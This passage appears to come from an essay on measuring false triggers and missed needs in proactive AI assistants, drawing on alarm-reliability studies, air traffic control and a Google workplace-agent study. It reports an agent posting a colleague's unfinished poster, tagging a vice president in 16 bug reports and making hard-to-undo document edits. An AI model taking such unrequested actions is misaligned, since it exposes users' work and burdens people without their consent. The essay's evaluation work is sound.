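Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to follow a drifting target while checking a hard-to-read gauge, and they had to report when the gauge left a safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and the fourth group's had 32 misses and no false alarms.

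False alarms did more damage than missed failures. Students scored 2.61 at telling failures from normal readings when their alarm missed failures, and 2.04 when it gave false alarms (higher is better). Students with no alarm scored 3.03, so the false-alarm group would have been better off without one.

The false alarms also reduced reliance. While the alarm was silent, students in that group followed the target less accurately than students with a perfect alarm, presumably because they kept checking the gauge even though their alarm never missed a failure. Misses reduced only reliance. However, the difference in joystick performance between the two error-prone alarms wasn't statistically significant. The students also still responded to 93% of the true alarms.

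It is hard to say how far this applies to a proactive assistant. The alarm in the experiment had a much higher FTR than the bolder assistant, 80% against 7%. But 44% of its alarms were false, while 90% of the bolder assistant's actions on the day of use were unwanted. The second comparison is probably the better guide to trust, because users notice the messages and not the moments when nothing happens. The students also learned about every miss, because the screen flashed red after a wrong answer. Phone owners seldom find out about help that never came, so misses should harm their trust less.

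Evidence from real work is less alarming. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts, of which 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded, so they weren't depending on it. Studies of drivers have had mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which people ignored warnings whether the system's reliability was high or low. It also cites simulator studies in which compliance fell as false alarms increased, and others in which it didn't.

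False triggers can wear away trust, but skilled people who can check for themselves may tolerate many of them. Air traffic controllers are also paid to stay attentive, while phone owners can turn the assistant off, so I expect the cry wolf effect to be stronger among phone owners.

### When silence costs more

For a safety warning, a miss can be far worse than an interruption. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the "fail-safe approach" behind most safety alarms, in which designers set the threshold so low that the slightest deviation sets off the alarm, and accept that most alarms will be false. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* that systems for finding underwater mines in sonar images work the same way.

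By the cost rule, if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the assistant should warn whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1%. The two assistants in the worked day miss 60% and 80% of needs, so neither would be acceptable for safety warnings. But if a low threshold at all 500 moments led to an FTR of 20%, the user would get about 100 false warnings a day, which would be unbearable. If the assistant considered a safety warning at only five moments a day, such as when someone leaves the house with the stove on, the same rate would mean about one. A developer can therefore use a low threshold for dangers if the assistant checks for them only in a few well-chosen situations.

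Some people are glad of help they didn't ask for, even when nothing dangerous is at stake. One participant in the Google study had posted a design document that got lost in the chat. A month later, Team Agent brought it up when a technical lead asked for a good example, and the lead approved it. The agent was answering a question in that case, but other participants praised it for acting unprompted, when it suggested moving a long exchange into a meeting and when it persuaded two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to continue in a side thread.

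People also disagreed about the same behaviour. Qadri and colleagues describe one participant who was impressed when the agent privately objected to public criticism, and another who was "freaked" out when it privately objected to a sarcastic joke. An average FTR would hide this disagreement. Letting people configure the assistant themselves may help. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* reports a one-week trial in which 16 people configured their own AI writing partners, including when the partners should speak up. The suggestions worked best when they fitted the writer's current goal and left the writer in control.

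### Suggestions and executed actions

An unwanted action is harder to ignore than an unwanted suggestion because it has already happened. A participant in the Google study had left an unfinished poster in a shared folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, Team Agent posted the link, and anyone who saw the poster would have remembered it even if the message had been deleted. In another team, the agent tagged a vice president in 16 separate bug reports. When the agent made a series of edits to a shared document, the software had no easy way to isolate them and roll them back.

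FTR gives all of these the same weight as a message that someone swipes away. Suppose that dismissing a suggestion takes five seconds and undoing an action takes ten minutes. If the bolder assistant only makes suggestions, the user spends about three minutes a day dismissing its 34 false triggers. If it carries out 5% of them without asking, the total rises to about 20 minutes, 86% of which is spent undoing those actions.

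The quieter assistant could be much worse despite its lower FTR. If it always acted without asking, its 10 false triggers would take up more than an hour and a half of the user's time. The times are invented, but the ranking would stay the same even if they changed a lot. An evaluator can show this difference by reporting separate rates for unwanted suggestions, actions the user can undo and actions nobody can undo.

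Kaur and colleagues propose a "permission ladder", in which an assistant needs more permission for more consequential steps. Participants in the Google study wanted something similar. Several compared the agent to a new employee, who gets easy tasks first and more freedom after doing them well. Measuring the false trigger rate for suggestions could be part of such a trial period, but it wouldn't show whether the assistant can carry out a task safely.

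### What a released assistant can log

After release, nobody labels the decision moments. The software can record each suggestion it shows and whether the user opens, accepts, dismisses or ignores it. It can also record when the user reverses an action, asks for help or turns the assistant off.

These records are easy to misread. In the programming study, Chen and colleagues found that most interactions involved neither the "accept" nor the reject button, because students usually opened, copied or previewed suggestions. Students clicked "accept" 69 times and rejected a suggestion 6 times, but the resulting acceptance rate of 92% leaves out most interactions, and "accept" only added a suggestion to the chat. With smart glasses, the log may be even less informative, since a wearer who reads a bus time and starts running has no reason to press anything.

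*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimates that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route air traffic control were nuisances. The estimate is based on how long alerts lasted and how controllers responded, so it depends on how well a response, or the lack of one, shows whether the alert was useful.

Acceptance data don't measure missed needs, because a user can't accept or reject a suggestion that the assistant never made. Suppose the bolder assistant's log for a day shows 4 accepted suggestions and 34 dismissed ones. The log would be the same whether the user wanted help at 5, 10 or 40 moments, but the assistant would have met 80%, 40% or 10% of the needs, respectively.

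The same log gives a fairly good estimate of FTR. If all 34 dismissals were false triggers, the rate is between 6.9% and 7.4% in all three cases, because needs are too rare to change the number of no-action moments much. The true rate would be lower if some of the dismissals were wrong actions.

Judging an assistant by its acceptance rate can also lead a company to make it worse. The quieter assistant has a higher acceptance rate than the bolder one, 17% against 10%, though it helps half as often. Counting accepted suggestions instead makes the bolder one look better, but ignores its extra interruptions. Either number can also improve because annoyed users leave. If a team moves its conversations to a private chat, as some did at Google, the assistant has fewer chances to trigger falsely, so the log looks better.

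Finding missed needs takes other methods, and the easiest is to track requests for help. Chen and colleagues gave students a button for requesting suggestions. Students used it an average of 1.7 times per task with the standard version and 2.9 times with previews. A request soon after the assistant stayed silent may point to a missed need, but this method can't detect needs the user didn't notice.

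People can also judge afterwards when help would have been useful. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), 89 people chatted in groups of two to four for 15 to 25 minutes, then reread the transcript and wrote factual messages that could have helped. For each message, everyone in the group chose the best point to show it and an acceptable window around that point, or marked it as one the assistant shouldn't show. This produced 1,091 judgements, 707 of them from people who hadn't written the message, which helps check for writers overrating their own ideas. But each session took 90 minutes, so the method suits a small panel of volunteers better than a whole user base. People can overlook needs in hindsight too.

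A company with many users could have the assistant make occasional offers at random moments when it would otherwise have stayed silent. Health apps already randomise when they step in, as An describes. On the worked day, the bolder assistant is silent at about 462 moments, 6 of which are missed needs. Making an offer at 1% of those moments would add four or five offers a day and catch a missed need about once every 17 days. One user would supply too few examples to be useful, but 10,000 users would supply about 600 a day. They would also receive some 46,000 offers a day, nearly all unwanted, so the company should ask for consent first and run the experiment briefly. It should also limit the experiment to suggestions, so that the assistant never takes an action at random, such as sending someone's email.
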